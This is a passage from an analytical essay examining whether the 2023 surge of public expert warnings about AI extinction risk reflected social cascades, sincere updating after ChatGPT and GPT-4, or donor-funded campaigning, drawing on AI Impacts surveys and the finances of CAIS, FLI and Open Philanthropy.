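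CAIS's other stated aim was to create common knowledge, which private reassurance cannot produce. If a friend tells each of two worried researchers in the same department, in confidence, that the other is worried too, neither knows that the other has been told. Each still expects to shock the other by raising the subject. Once both names are on a public page, neither can suppose that the other is unaware.

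A public list can also work without the chain of examples that Granovetter's crowd needs. In the altered square, where the riot stops at one person, suppose somebody asks each person beforehand whether he would join if the other ninety-nine did. Everybody says yes, since nobody's threshold is above 99, and they can all start at once. An organizer who collects signatures in private and publishes them together does much the same. Someone who would never have gone first can sign if he is confident that his name will appear alongside those of reputable people.

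ABC quoted Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, as saying that the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that the threats are real. He used the phrase more loosely than CAIS did. The list of signatories could make it common knowledge that certain people were worried, but not that they were right, which LeCun and others disputed.

The hidden-view account has two problems. First, the view was not very well hidden. People had already published it under their own names in the older works cited in the pause letter's footnotes. Only some people can have been keeping quiet, perhaps those with most to lose, such as company heads and professors with no previous connection to the subject. Second, Kuran's model also allows for people publicly adopting a view they do not hold. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini without having changed their minds.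 Once a warning about AI had become respectable, some people may similarly have signed while privately thinking it overdone. Telling them from sincere signers would require evidence of what they thought in private, such as anonymous surveys taken before and after the statements.

Kuran argues that after a revolution, almost any writer can use the newly visible grievances to show that it was bound to happen. Someone who looks back from the surge at years of grants to AI safety groups is in the same position. The grants were real, but they look like steps towards 2023 partly because we know what happened that year.

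### Starting a cascade on purpose

Kuran later studied public scares with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the more likely it seems, which leads more people to talk about it. Some of those who join in are learning from others, as in the model with the hints. Others only want approval, or want to avoid looking stupid or callous. The two motives reinforce each other because an onlooker can't tell who is sincere.

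Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such a process "availability entrepreneurs". They include Lois Marie Gibbs, who campaigned about buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and members of the Natural Resources Defense Council who campaigned against Alar, a chemical used on apples. Availability entrepreneurs draw attention to a chosen problem, offer an interpretation of it and often give selected information to journalists. Kuran and Sunstein say that their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both, and that many, perhaps most, more or less believe what they claim.

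CAIS fits the description well. It chose the danger, summarized it in one sentence, ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war, which everybody can picture, and gave newspapers a list of famous signatories. An organizer of this kind can plan the beginning without controlling what follows. If it recruits the first fifty signatories and the next thousand people join because of those fifty, then the campaign and people's willingness to follow one another both explain the result.

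Kuran and Sunstein add that an entrepreneur can start a cascade only if enough people are already receptive. After months of ChatGPT, many people were receptive to warnings about AI. Kuran and Sunstein also argue that the weaker side in a political contest can win by timing its campaign well, and that the winners then seem to have had far greater resources than they did. Critics who infer the power of effective altruist donors from the success of the 2023 statements may therefore be overestimating it, because success can make a modest operation look formidable.

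Marc Andreessen, who made the astroturf charge in December 2023, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. His post *Availability Cascades*, which does not discuss AI, counts activists and nonprofits as availability entrepreneurs, but also startup founders, politicians and Andreessen himself, since he hopes the post will start a cascade about the idea. By this standard, both CAIS and the super PAC network that his firm helps to fund are availability entrepreneurs. He also says, correctly, that the size of a cascade does not indicate how important its subject is, so showing that the surge was a cascade would not show that the fear was mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are scares that they consider exaggerated, but they also count the struggle for black civil rights among the movements that show striking cascades.

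### Did the signers see one another's names?

An information cascade requires people to choose in turn and to see what others chose. CAIS collected its first names privately and published them together on 30 May. If it told nobody who else had signed, these people could not have copied one another's signatures, and the shared date reflects CAIS's schedule rather than when each person decided. Their names would also be better evidence, since Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group can do better when nobody sees the early choices until a number of people have decided. If instead a professor received an email saying that Hinton and Bengio had already signed, he was choosing in sequence, though outsiders could not see it. ABC did not report whether CAIS had shown each of the industry leaders the others' names.

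The pause letter is a clearer case, because FLI kept adding names after publication. Anyone who signed in the last days of March could see who had already signed. The list also contained false names for a time, so some later signers may have followed people who had never signed, a possibility that the model with the hints does not include.

The order of events over the whole spring, from the pause letter to the extinction statement, also looks like a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein note that if people did not differ in how they respond, they would all react to news at the same moment, producing a sudden shift by independent actors rather than a cascade. A cascade therefore requires a staggered order, but a staggered order can have other causes. Researchers tried GPT-4 at different times, and some took longer than others to decide what they thought of it. The extinction statement was also an easier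 request than the pause letter, so the company heads who joined in May may have been responding to that difference and not to the people who had signed the letter. The reasons late signers gave at the time would be better evidence, including whether they mentioned GPT-4 or Hinton.

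## The case that experts changed their minds on their own

Many experts could have changed their minds in the same few months without anyone organizing them, because they were all looking at the same new evidence. On this account, that evidence was ChatGPT and GPT-4. Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT, and rivals such as Google's Bard soon followed. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, wrote of "a spasm of AI introductions". This would explain why the surge in expert concern came in 2023.

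### What the new models were evidence of

The argument that AI could be catastrophic assumes that machines will become more capable than people and that such machines will be hard to control. GPT-4 was strong evidence about capability but weak evidence about control. Someone who thought superhuman machines would be harmless therefore had no reason to worry that they might arrive sooner. LeCun held roughly this view. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he expected intelligent machines to bring "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that they would dominate people just because they were smarter.

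So the new models could alarm only people who already took the control problem fairly seriously. Most of them had probably learned about it from books and papers written before 2023, some by people in the funded network. Experts could therefore have changed their minds sincerely and without prompting in spring 2023, and still have been influenced by years of field-building.

A researcher could also become more worried because she expects superhuman AI sooner, even if she thinks it no more dangerous than before. Suppose she is nearly certain that somebody will build it eventually, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would end in catastrophe. Before ChatGPT she sees a 10% chance that it will arrive within twenty years, and afterwards an 80% chance. Her estimate of a catastrophe within twenty years rises from 1% to 8%, but her estimate of a catastrophe at any time stays just under 10%.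 She has a good reason to sign a letter in 2023 that she would have ignored in 2021, but if a pollster asked her in both years how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she would give the same answer.

### Hinton

Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Fortune quoted, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had once thought this could take up to 50 years and now tentatively guessed 5 to 20. The magazine traces the change to the previous five years of progress. The interview, which Happist's *AI 대부, 제프리 힌튼이 인공지능을 두려워하는 이유를 설명하는 제프리 힌튼 인터뷰* (2023) translated into Korean, describes his amazement at GPT-4.

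He also had a theoretical reason to change his mind. For years he had believed that artificial neural networks were inferior to the brain. By May 2023 he was arguing that digital machines have an advantage, because many copies of a model can share what each has learned, while people have to explain things in speech, at about 39 bits per second. He could have made this argument before GPT-4, so the model may have prompted him to reconsider his earlier view more than it proved anything.

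Hinton also became freer to speak. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that he left Google partly because of his age, 75, and partly because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. He also wanted to discuss safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, and said he couldn't do that while Google paid him, according to *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*. The financial tie he described as a constraint was therefore to his employer, and he left partly so that he could speak.

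Hinton gave these interviews within days of resigning, when he had little time to polish his account, and about four weeks before CAIS published his name at the top of its list. CAIS did not have to persuade him to speak publicly, though it did decide where his name went and which sentence appeared above it. He has kept to his view since. In September 2026, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quoted him as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable".

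### Bengio and his funders

Bengio gave a fuller account in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and understood its argument about losing control of AI. But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his work. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but over the next month or two it impressed him more and more. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to give neural networks, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little apart from computing power and training. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

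Bengio's concern grew during the winter and spring, and he signed the pause letter. He writes in the essay that he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If the events happened in that order, he signed because of concerns about capability and timing, and became convinced about the control problem later. According to Time magazine's profile, he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, which sounds more sudden than a search for mistakes. People often remember a change of mind as neater than it was, and Bengio warns in the essay that his thinking is probably still subject to bias.

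Bengio's change of mind would be an excellent example of independent updating if he had not been in contact with the funded network for years. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at his institute, now called Mila. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), $1.6 million of this was for Bengio and his co-investigators, and the rest was for two professors at McGill University. Open Philanthropy's staff had met him and several of his students during "outreach to machine learning researchers". They hoped he would become a valuable member of the AI safety community, encourage his lab to take part and help train people for the field. Open Philanthropy also gave Mila $237,931 to study whether AI could be conscious, and separately recommended $2 million over two years for safety research there.

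In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion of the 2017 grant, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" of AI safety three years earlier and thought an FLI conference had changed his mind. Another credited David Krueger, a graduate student who ran AI safety meetups at MILA. These are recollections from a web forum and shouldn't carry much weight. Still, Bengio thanks Krueger at the end of his 2023 essay, and he says in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. The essay mentions neither the grant nor the conference.

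The network more plausibly influenced Bengio by helping to make the argument for AI risk familiar to him than by funding his institute. Open Philanthropy's own staff thought the institute was already fairly well funded and could use only a limited amount of extra money, so the funder had little financial hold over him. He also remained unworried for more than five years after the grant began, then changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release. Knowing the argument may have helped him see a reason to worry where another researcher might have seen only a clever chatbot. But familiarity alone was not enough to cause alarm, since LeCun had also heard the argument and rejected it.

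### People who had warned for years

Russell was warning about advanced AI years before 2023, so his signatures are not evidence that he changed his mind that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an essay he wrote in 2014 for the argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He made the case in a book in 2019. Tegmark and Hendrycks were also early to warn about AI.

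Some signatories had warned about AI for years, and for them the question is why so many more people listened in 2023. ChatGPT is an obvious answer, because reporters who had just used it no longer needed much persuading that the subject was newsworthy. The new models could therefore have enlarged the surge without changing any expert's estimate of the danger, by giving people who had always worried an audience. A count of experts who changed their minds should exclude these long-standing warners, but it is hard to say how many signatories would remain, since most did not publish an account like Bengio's.

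### What researchers said anonymously

Two famous converts may not be typical. Anonymous surveys are a harder test, because respondents don't have to impress colleagues or worry about offending an employer. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the same survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 round took place before ChatGPT was released, and the 2023 round seven months after GPT-4.

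In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 people responded. For the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered $50 to participants and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to accept. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the ones about extinction were answered by far fewer people.

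| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Mean 15.7%, median 5% (149 answers) | Mean 16.2%, median 5% (1,321 answers) |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | Mean 20.5%, median 10% (162 answers) | Mean 19.4%, median 10% (661 answers) |
| Chance that the long-run effect of machines that outdo people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Mean 14%, median 5% (559 answers) | Mean 9%, median 5% (2,704 answers) |

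The medians did not change. The mean rose by half a percentage point on the most general question and fell on the other two. On the question about long-run effects, the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more dropped from 48% to 38%. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so its margin of error is wide. Based on the spread of the answers, the true change in its mean could be anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. This range rules out a doubling of researchers' estimates but not a modest increase.

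If most experts had come to fear extinction because of GPT-4, their survey answers should have gone up. Public statements evidently moved much further than private estimates, as both the campaign and cascade explanations predict. There was also already plenty of worry before ChatGPT that an organizer or a brave colleague could bring into the open, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The earlier worry makes Hendrycks's claim about privately held fears more believable, but he was talking about industry leaders, not researchers who publish conference papers.

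The result also counts against the view that the campaign changed experts' beliefs. By October 2023 researchers had had months to read both statements, yet their estimates of the risk of extinction had not risen. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers about people's concerns over future risks from AI, more than half attributed them "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

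### The belief that did move

Researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 that date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Of the 32 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2022 and 2023, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later.

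Hinton and Bengio said they had changed their minds about timing, the same belief that changed in the imaginary researcher. This is the best evidence for independent updating. A change in expected timing would explain why people who had long put the chance of disaster at 5% or 10% began to treat it as urgent.

There are two difficulties. First, if powerful AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so one might expect researchers to report a higher overall risk, and they did not. Perhaps some found ChatGPT reassuring because it mostly did what people asked. Second, no survey question measured urgency directly in both years. Grace and colleagues first asked about extinction within the next hundred years in 2023, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A hundred years is also too long to separate "soon" from "eventually" when the typical forecast for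 human-level machines is a couple of decades away. A question about the next twenty years would have been much more useful.

### Why the surveys don't settle it

The signatories were too few to change the survey averages much. Suppose that 200 of the scientists who signed the extinction statement were among the 18,459 researchers whom Grace and colleagues could reach, and that all of them had raised their estimate from 5% to 50%. The mean for the whole group would have risen by about half a point, and the median would not have changed. So the surveys are good evidence that the field as a whole did not become much more afraid of extinction, but they can't show whether the people who signed did. Each survey also used a fresh sample, so the results can't show whether some people became more worried while others became less so.

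It is also unclear whether researchers revise an estimate like 5% in response to evidence. The median answer on long-run effects was 5% in 2016 too, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Researchers may be using 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and someone could become much more worried and still give the same answer. Many may not have thought about the question enough to have a stable estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a separate survey, finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

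Who answers matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question before the event began. Their median fell in the 40–60% range, around ten times that of the AI researchers. People who attend an event about human extinction are not a random sample. Grace and colleagues had far better protection against this bias, and only about a tenth of their respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But the sorts of people whose signatures made news were less likely to respond. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

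The survey also has ties to the disputed network. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 round, and the acknowledgments thank Tegmark, Tallinn, Hendrycks and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy. Even if the organizers chose questions likely to produce alarming numbers, as a critic could reasonably suspect, that slant would affect 2022 and 2023 about equally and so largely cancel out of the comparison. The survey gave the donors no evidence that alarm was spreading among scientists, if that was what they wanted. Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis in advance, which limited their room to pick a convenient result afterwards.

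AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026. The Czech technology site Smartmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. About a tenth of those contacted took part. If these figures come from the general question, the median doubled in fourteen months. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fewer than one respondent in ten moves to a higher answer. The mean rose by less than two points, barely more than chance would produce if the answers were as spread out as in 2023. If the figures come from the question about inability to control AI, the median had not changed since 2022 and the mean had fallen slightly.

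On the more generous reading, private estimates did start to rise, but only after the public statements. Researchers' views on policy may have followed a similar course. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, about 35% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions differ, so the gap is not a precise measure of change. But if it reflects a real shift, much of the field came to agree with the letter some time after press attention to it had faded.

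## Who paid, how much and when

Open Philanthropy's long involvement can't explain why the warnings came in 2023, but both nonprofits that published them had recently become much richer. FLI spent less than half a million dollars in 2020, then received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. CAIS received $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another $4 million the month before the extinction statement.

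The table lists the main gifts to those two groups and to three organizations that put AI specialists into Washington's policy debates. The amounts don't add up to a meaningful total because some are promises, one is a paper value and the rest are ordinary grants.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million, pledged | Research grants on AI safety |
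| 2015–2020 | Open Philanthropy | FLI | $1.9 million in six grants | Research grants, then general support |
| From 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Founding and running the center |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | FLI | $665.8 million on paper | No conditions |
| 2021 | Musk Foundation | FLI | $4 million | Not stated |
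| 2022 | FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange | CAIS | About $6.5 million | Not stated |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Horizon Institute for Public Service | About $3 million | Fellowships in government and think tanks |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5.16 million | General support |
| 2022–23 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1.43 million | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes |
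| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $4.03 million | General support |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND, a research organization that advises the US government | $15.5 million | Work on emerging technology |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1.87 million | Exit grant |

### CAIS and the word "advocacy"

General support is money that a nonprofit can spend as it chooses. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes CAIS's work as "technical research and field-building". When Open Philanthropy gave CAIS another $4,025,729, it described that work as "research, field-building, and advocacy". Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* dates the second award to April 2023. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

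This grant is the strongest evidence in the record for the campaign explanation. Open Philanthropy gave money to CAIS, which it described as doing advocacy, and within two months CAIS published the year's most widely reported warning about AI. But this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for the statement. The grant wasn't tied to a project, and Open Philanthropy's staff may have written the description after 30 May, when anyone would have called CAIS an advocacy group. The statement also can't have cost much, since it needed only a sentence, a web page and many emails.

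According to Open Philanthropy, the $1.43 million grant paid for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety, a workshop on adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Prizes and workshops give an organization contacts among researchers, which helps when it later seeks their signatures.

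Open Philanthropy then stopped funding CAIS. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* reproduces the text of the final award, $1,866,559 meant to cover about a year of operating costs. The four grants totaled roughly $12.5 million, of which $10.6 million seems to have come before the extinction statement. A donor running a publicity campaign would be unlikely to drop its most successful organizer less than five months after the success. The grant text includes no reason for the exit. Perhaps the staff thought that CAIS, now famous, could find other donors, or perhaps they disliked its direction.

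CAIS had also taken money from FTX. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its bankruptcy lawyers tried to recover its gifts, and in October 2023 they asked a court for permission to demand CAIS's records of about $6.5 million that FTX had sent it in 2022. Judging by the dates, Open Philanthropy's first grant may have replaced money that CAIS could no longer count on. If so, the grant kept CAIS going and enlarged it less than the amount suggests.

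### How FLI came to have an endowment

FLI was a small charity for most of its history. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects its tax returns, shows average spending of about $1.9 million a year from 2015 to 2020. In 2020 FLI spent $468,809 and reported no salaries. Musk's $10 million pledge launched its research grants in 2015, but FLI reported only $2.1 million in contributions that year, so he must have paid in installments or by another route. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI totaling $1.9 million, the last in 2020. The largest, $1,186,000, was for reducing risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $500,000, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*.

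The grantmaker that David Sacks accused of buying a global public relations campaign had apparently given FLI nothing for more than two years before the pause letter. FLI's money in 2023 came from Buterin, who had come into it unexpectedly. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* relates his account. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of all their coins to promote it. The price rose until his holding was worth more than $1 billion on paper. Expecting the bubble to burst, he sold some coins and gave the proceeds to various causes, then split the remaining coins between Indian medical relief and FLI.

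InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, values the gift to FLI at $665.8 million. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, put the Indian donation at an estimated $1.2 billion, including some other joke tokens. If Buterin gave each side half of the coins, most of the difference must come from the price used to value them. Selling so many coins would have pushed the price down, so nobody could have sold them all at the quoted price.

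A charity records donated assets at their value on the day they arrive, and reports a loss if it later sells them for less. On its 2021 tax return, FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions and a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets, and it ended the year with $537 million. These figures roughly agree with Buterin's recollection that FLI raised about $500 million from the coins, far more than he had thought possible. The other $4.7 million in contributions did not come from the coins, and most of it was probably the $4 million that, according to Fortune (2022), the Musk Foundation sent FLI.

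The next year FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments and gave away $372.7 million, according to its *2023 financial statement*. Much of the money it gave away went to affiliated organizations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists a grant of $162,587,667 to set up the Lightcone Foundation. Siviq, which republishes tax returns, shows the new foundation receiving the same sum from related organizations in 2022 and holding $147.7 million at the end of the year. Tegmark was its president, and its board also included Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director. Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, is a separate organization. Another new affiliate, the Future of Life Foundation, received $25 million in 2022 and spent none of it, according to Cause IQ.

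This explains why FLI's balance sheet showed net assets of only $1.2 million at the end of 2023, even though FLI says Buterin's gift partly serves as an endowment, which is money a charity keeps invested to spend over many years. The endowment was held largely in Lightcone, under many of the same people, and FLI could draw on it when needed.

### Received, held and spent

The Future of Life Institute's figures for 2023, the year of the pause letter, show why a donation is a poor measure of an advocacy budget. They come mostly from the institute's *Audited Financial Statements*.

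| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income FLI stated for the year | $624,714 |
| Donated securities | $4,250,000 |
| Total spending | $16,317,712 |
| Of which grants to other charities | $9,199,231 |
| Of which FLI's own programs | $6,099,006 |
| Of which management | $1,019,475 |
| Marketing and communication, included in its own programs | $960,938 |

InfluenceWatch reports that $600,000 of FLI's stated income came from one person. FLI apparently left the securities out of its stated income, which would make sense if they were a transfer from Lightcone. A similar contribution of $21.05 million in 2024 seems to have been such a transfer, since Kindora lists a Lightcone grant to FLI of exactly that size for that year. FLI therefore spent about 26 times what it raised from outside, and covered nearly all of the difference with savings and securities.

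Less than 6% of the $16.3 million went to marketing and communication. Staff, lawyers and events also served advocacy, so FLI's own advocacy cost somewhere between $1 million and the $6.1 million it spent on all of its programs. The grants may also have paid for some advocacy by other people. The split between FLI's own work and its grants depends on the bookkeeping, because FLI counted about $658,000 in contracts and awards as grants in its earlier statement for 2023 but as program spending in the audited one.

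These sums are modest for a national publicity campaign, and they cover the whole year, although FLI published its letter in March. The bigger change since 2020 was in staffing. FLI paid no salaries in 2020, about $190,000 in 2021 and $2.1 million in 2022. By then it had two directors working on policy and another in charge of communications. Buterin's money had paid for a permanent staff by the time GPT-4 came out, which is a more believable effect than buying professors' opinions.

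The advocacy budget grew fastest after the surge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $1.9 million on marketing and communication in 2024. According to its *Financial Statements*, it spent $5.8 million in 2025, six times the 2023 figure, out of total spending of $46.2 million. Lightcone provided $45.2 million that year, and the auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99% of FLI's revenue.

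The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports more than 1,800 donations since 2014 in *Finances*. An earlier version of the page put income from individual and new donors at $85,000 for 2024, about half a percent of what FLI spent, so the number of donations may suggest broader support than it has. FLI says that it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build AGI, and that no donor other than Tallinn, who sits on its board, influences its positions. But Fortune described Musk as an adviser to FLI in 2022, a year after his foundation gave it $4 million. Advisers don't always get their way, and Musk's own AI company did not yet exist, but FLI's description of its donors would be more convincing if it mentioned his reported role.

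### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from how FLI was using his gift. He said FLI had won him over in 2021 with a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work for peace and better public reasoning, but had since turned to cultural and political action. He feared that heavily funded political campaigns could end up "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that. He argued that rules requiring AI models to refuse dangerous requests would be easy to get around, and that governments might respond by banning open-source systems or favoring one approved company. He preferred to fund defenses, and had recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and systems.

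According to Buterin, FLI answered that the situation had changed since 2021, that AGI had come closer, and that somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. FLI did not immediately reply when CoinDesk (2026) asked for comment. Buterin said he had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public, but he was "heartened" by some of its recent work, including a declaration on AI that drew support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

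Buterin's complaint was reasonable, but he had given the money without conditions, and FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His complaint is also evidence against one version of the campaign explanation, because the largest donor to the organization behind the pause letter did not give the money for a political campaign and objected when he thought it was funding one.

CoinDesk wrote that FLI was spending hundreds of millions of dollars in ways that made Buterin uncomfortable. FLI's accounts don't support that figure for FLI alone. It spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, more than half of it on grants. Its affiliates have their own budgets, so the combined total could be higher.

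### Washington, London and the universities

Open Philanthropy gave far more to Washington's think tanks than to either organizer. CSET received $97 million, nearly eight times CAIS's total from the same donor, and the first $55 million arrived four years before the 2023 surge. CSET neither wrote nor circulated the two statements. RAND's grants came in 2023, too late to explain the alarm already building that spring. Horizon received the least of the three, $3 million, but its funding was the most direct because it paid for people to work inside government offices.

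Other 2022 grants went to established Washington institutions. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, received $4.8 million for work on AI governance. The Wilson Center, which runs courses for congressional staff, received $2 million for an AI policy training program, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace received about $600,000.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy granted at least $72 million for work on risks from advanced AI. The largest grants were $14.5 million for projects on aligning deep learning systems with human intentions, $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. CAIS's $5.16 million was about 7% of the total. This pattern fits field-building much better than preparation for a publicity campaign the following spring.

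The sums in Britain were smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $457,380 in October 2022 for a London program, run by Connor Leahy's company Conjecture, that trained AI safety researchers. It gave a further grant of about $224,000 in May 2023, the month CAIS published its statement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks.

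In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that money from the same movement was helping student groups at Stanford and other elite universities recruit undergraduates to work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's grants fit that account. It gave $250,000 for an AI safety office at Harvard in August 2022 and set aside $3.1 million for a fellowship for university organizers the next month. The reporting made the movement look calculating, and using generous funding to recruit undergraduates into a cause does deserve scrutiny. Undergraduates' names did not make the statements newsworthy, though, and student groups are more likely to matter later, once their members have taken jobs at AI labs and in government.

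### The money on the other side

People who worried more about the harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and surveillance, had wealthy donors too. On 1 November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced that they would put more than $200 million into AI that protects democracy, workers and the public. That is about sixteen times the four Open Philanthropy grants to CAIS, though the foundations were promising future grants and CAIS had already received its money. The pledge came five months after the extinction statement. In the spring, the organizers of the two statements may well have had more money available, and the foundations may have been responding to that advantage.

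The technology companies had much more to spend on politics than either group of donors. Meta reported about $19 million in federal lobbying for 2023, roughly twenty times FLI's whole marketing budget. That total covered every subject that concerned the company, from privacy to taxes, and the share spent on AI is unknown. OpenAI reported only about $260,000, although Altman could get a meeting with almost any politician without a lobbyist. Meta's view of the danger, which was roughly LeCun's, did not win in 2023, which suggests that spending did not decide the argument.

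Spending on both sides has since grown greatly. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would help counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Hinton. Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million but recently backed out of giving another $25 million, and Brockman called the network a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days. Its organizers say donors were reacting to the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

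Critics sometimes treat these later sums as if they dated from 2023, or mix them with sums of a different kind. In the New York Post's version of the Bull Moose Project's figures, which Pixel Envy quotes and calls deceptive, the $611 million also includes gifts to dark money groups (which don't disclose their donors) and AI safety organizations such as FLI. Buterin's gift to FLI alone was worth more than $611 million on paper, so the total must either exclude it or value it very differently.

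### What the dates can show

Some funding arrived before the statements, so the timing does not rule out the campaign explanation. But some of that funding may have been a reaction to the same evidence that moved the experts. Open Philanthropy made its April 2023 grant to CAIS a month after GPT-4 was released, and the model that alarmed Bengio may have alarmed Open Philanthropy's staff too.

Buterin's gift is more useful here because it had nothing to do with progress in AI. FLI became rich because a joke cryptocurrency soared in 2021, which AI researchers could not also have been reacting to. The surge did not follow in 2021 or 2022, but came within months of ChatGPT's release. This suggests that money was not enough to cause the surge without a striking new model.

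The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes an open letter against nuclear escalation that FLI published that year, after receiving Buterin's money and while Russia's war in Ukraine was in the news. Just over a thousand people signed it, including seven Nobel laureates. The pause letter had more signatures within about a week. FLI may have promoted the nuclear letter less, and a letter against nuclear war is not very newsworthy. But the organization and donor were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the subject and the timing.

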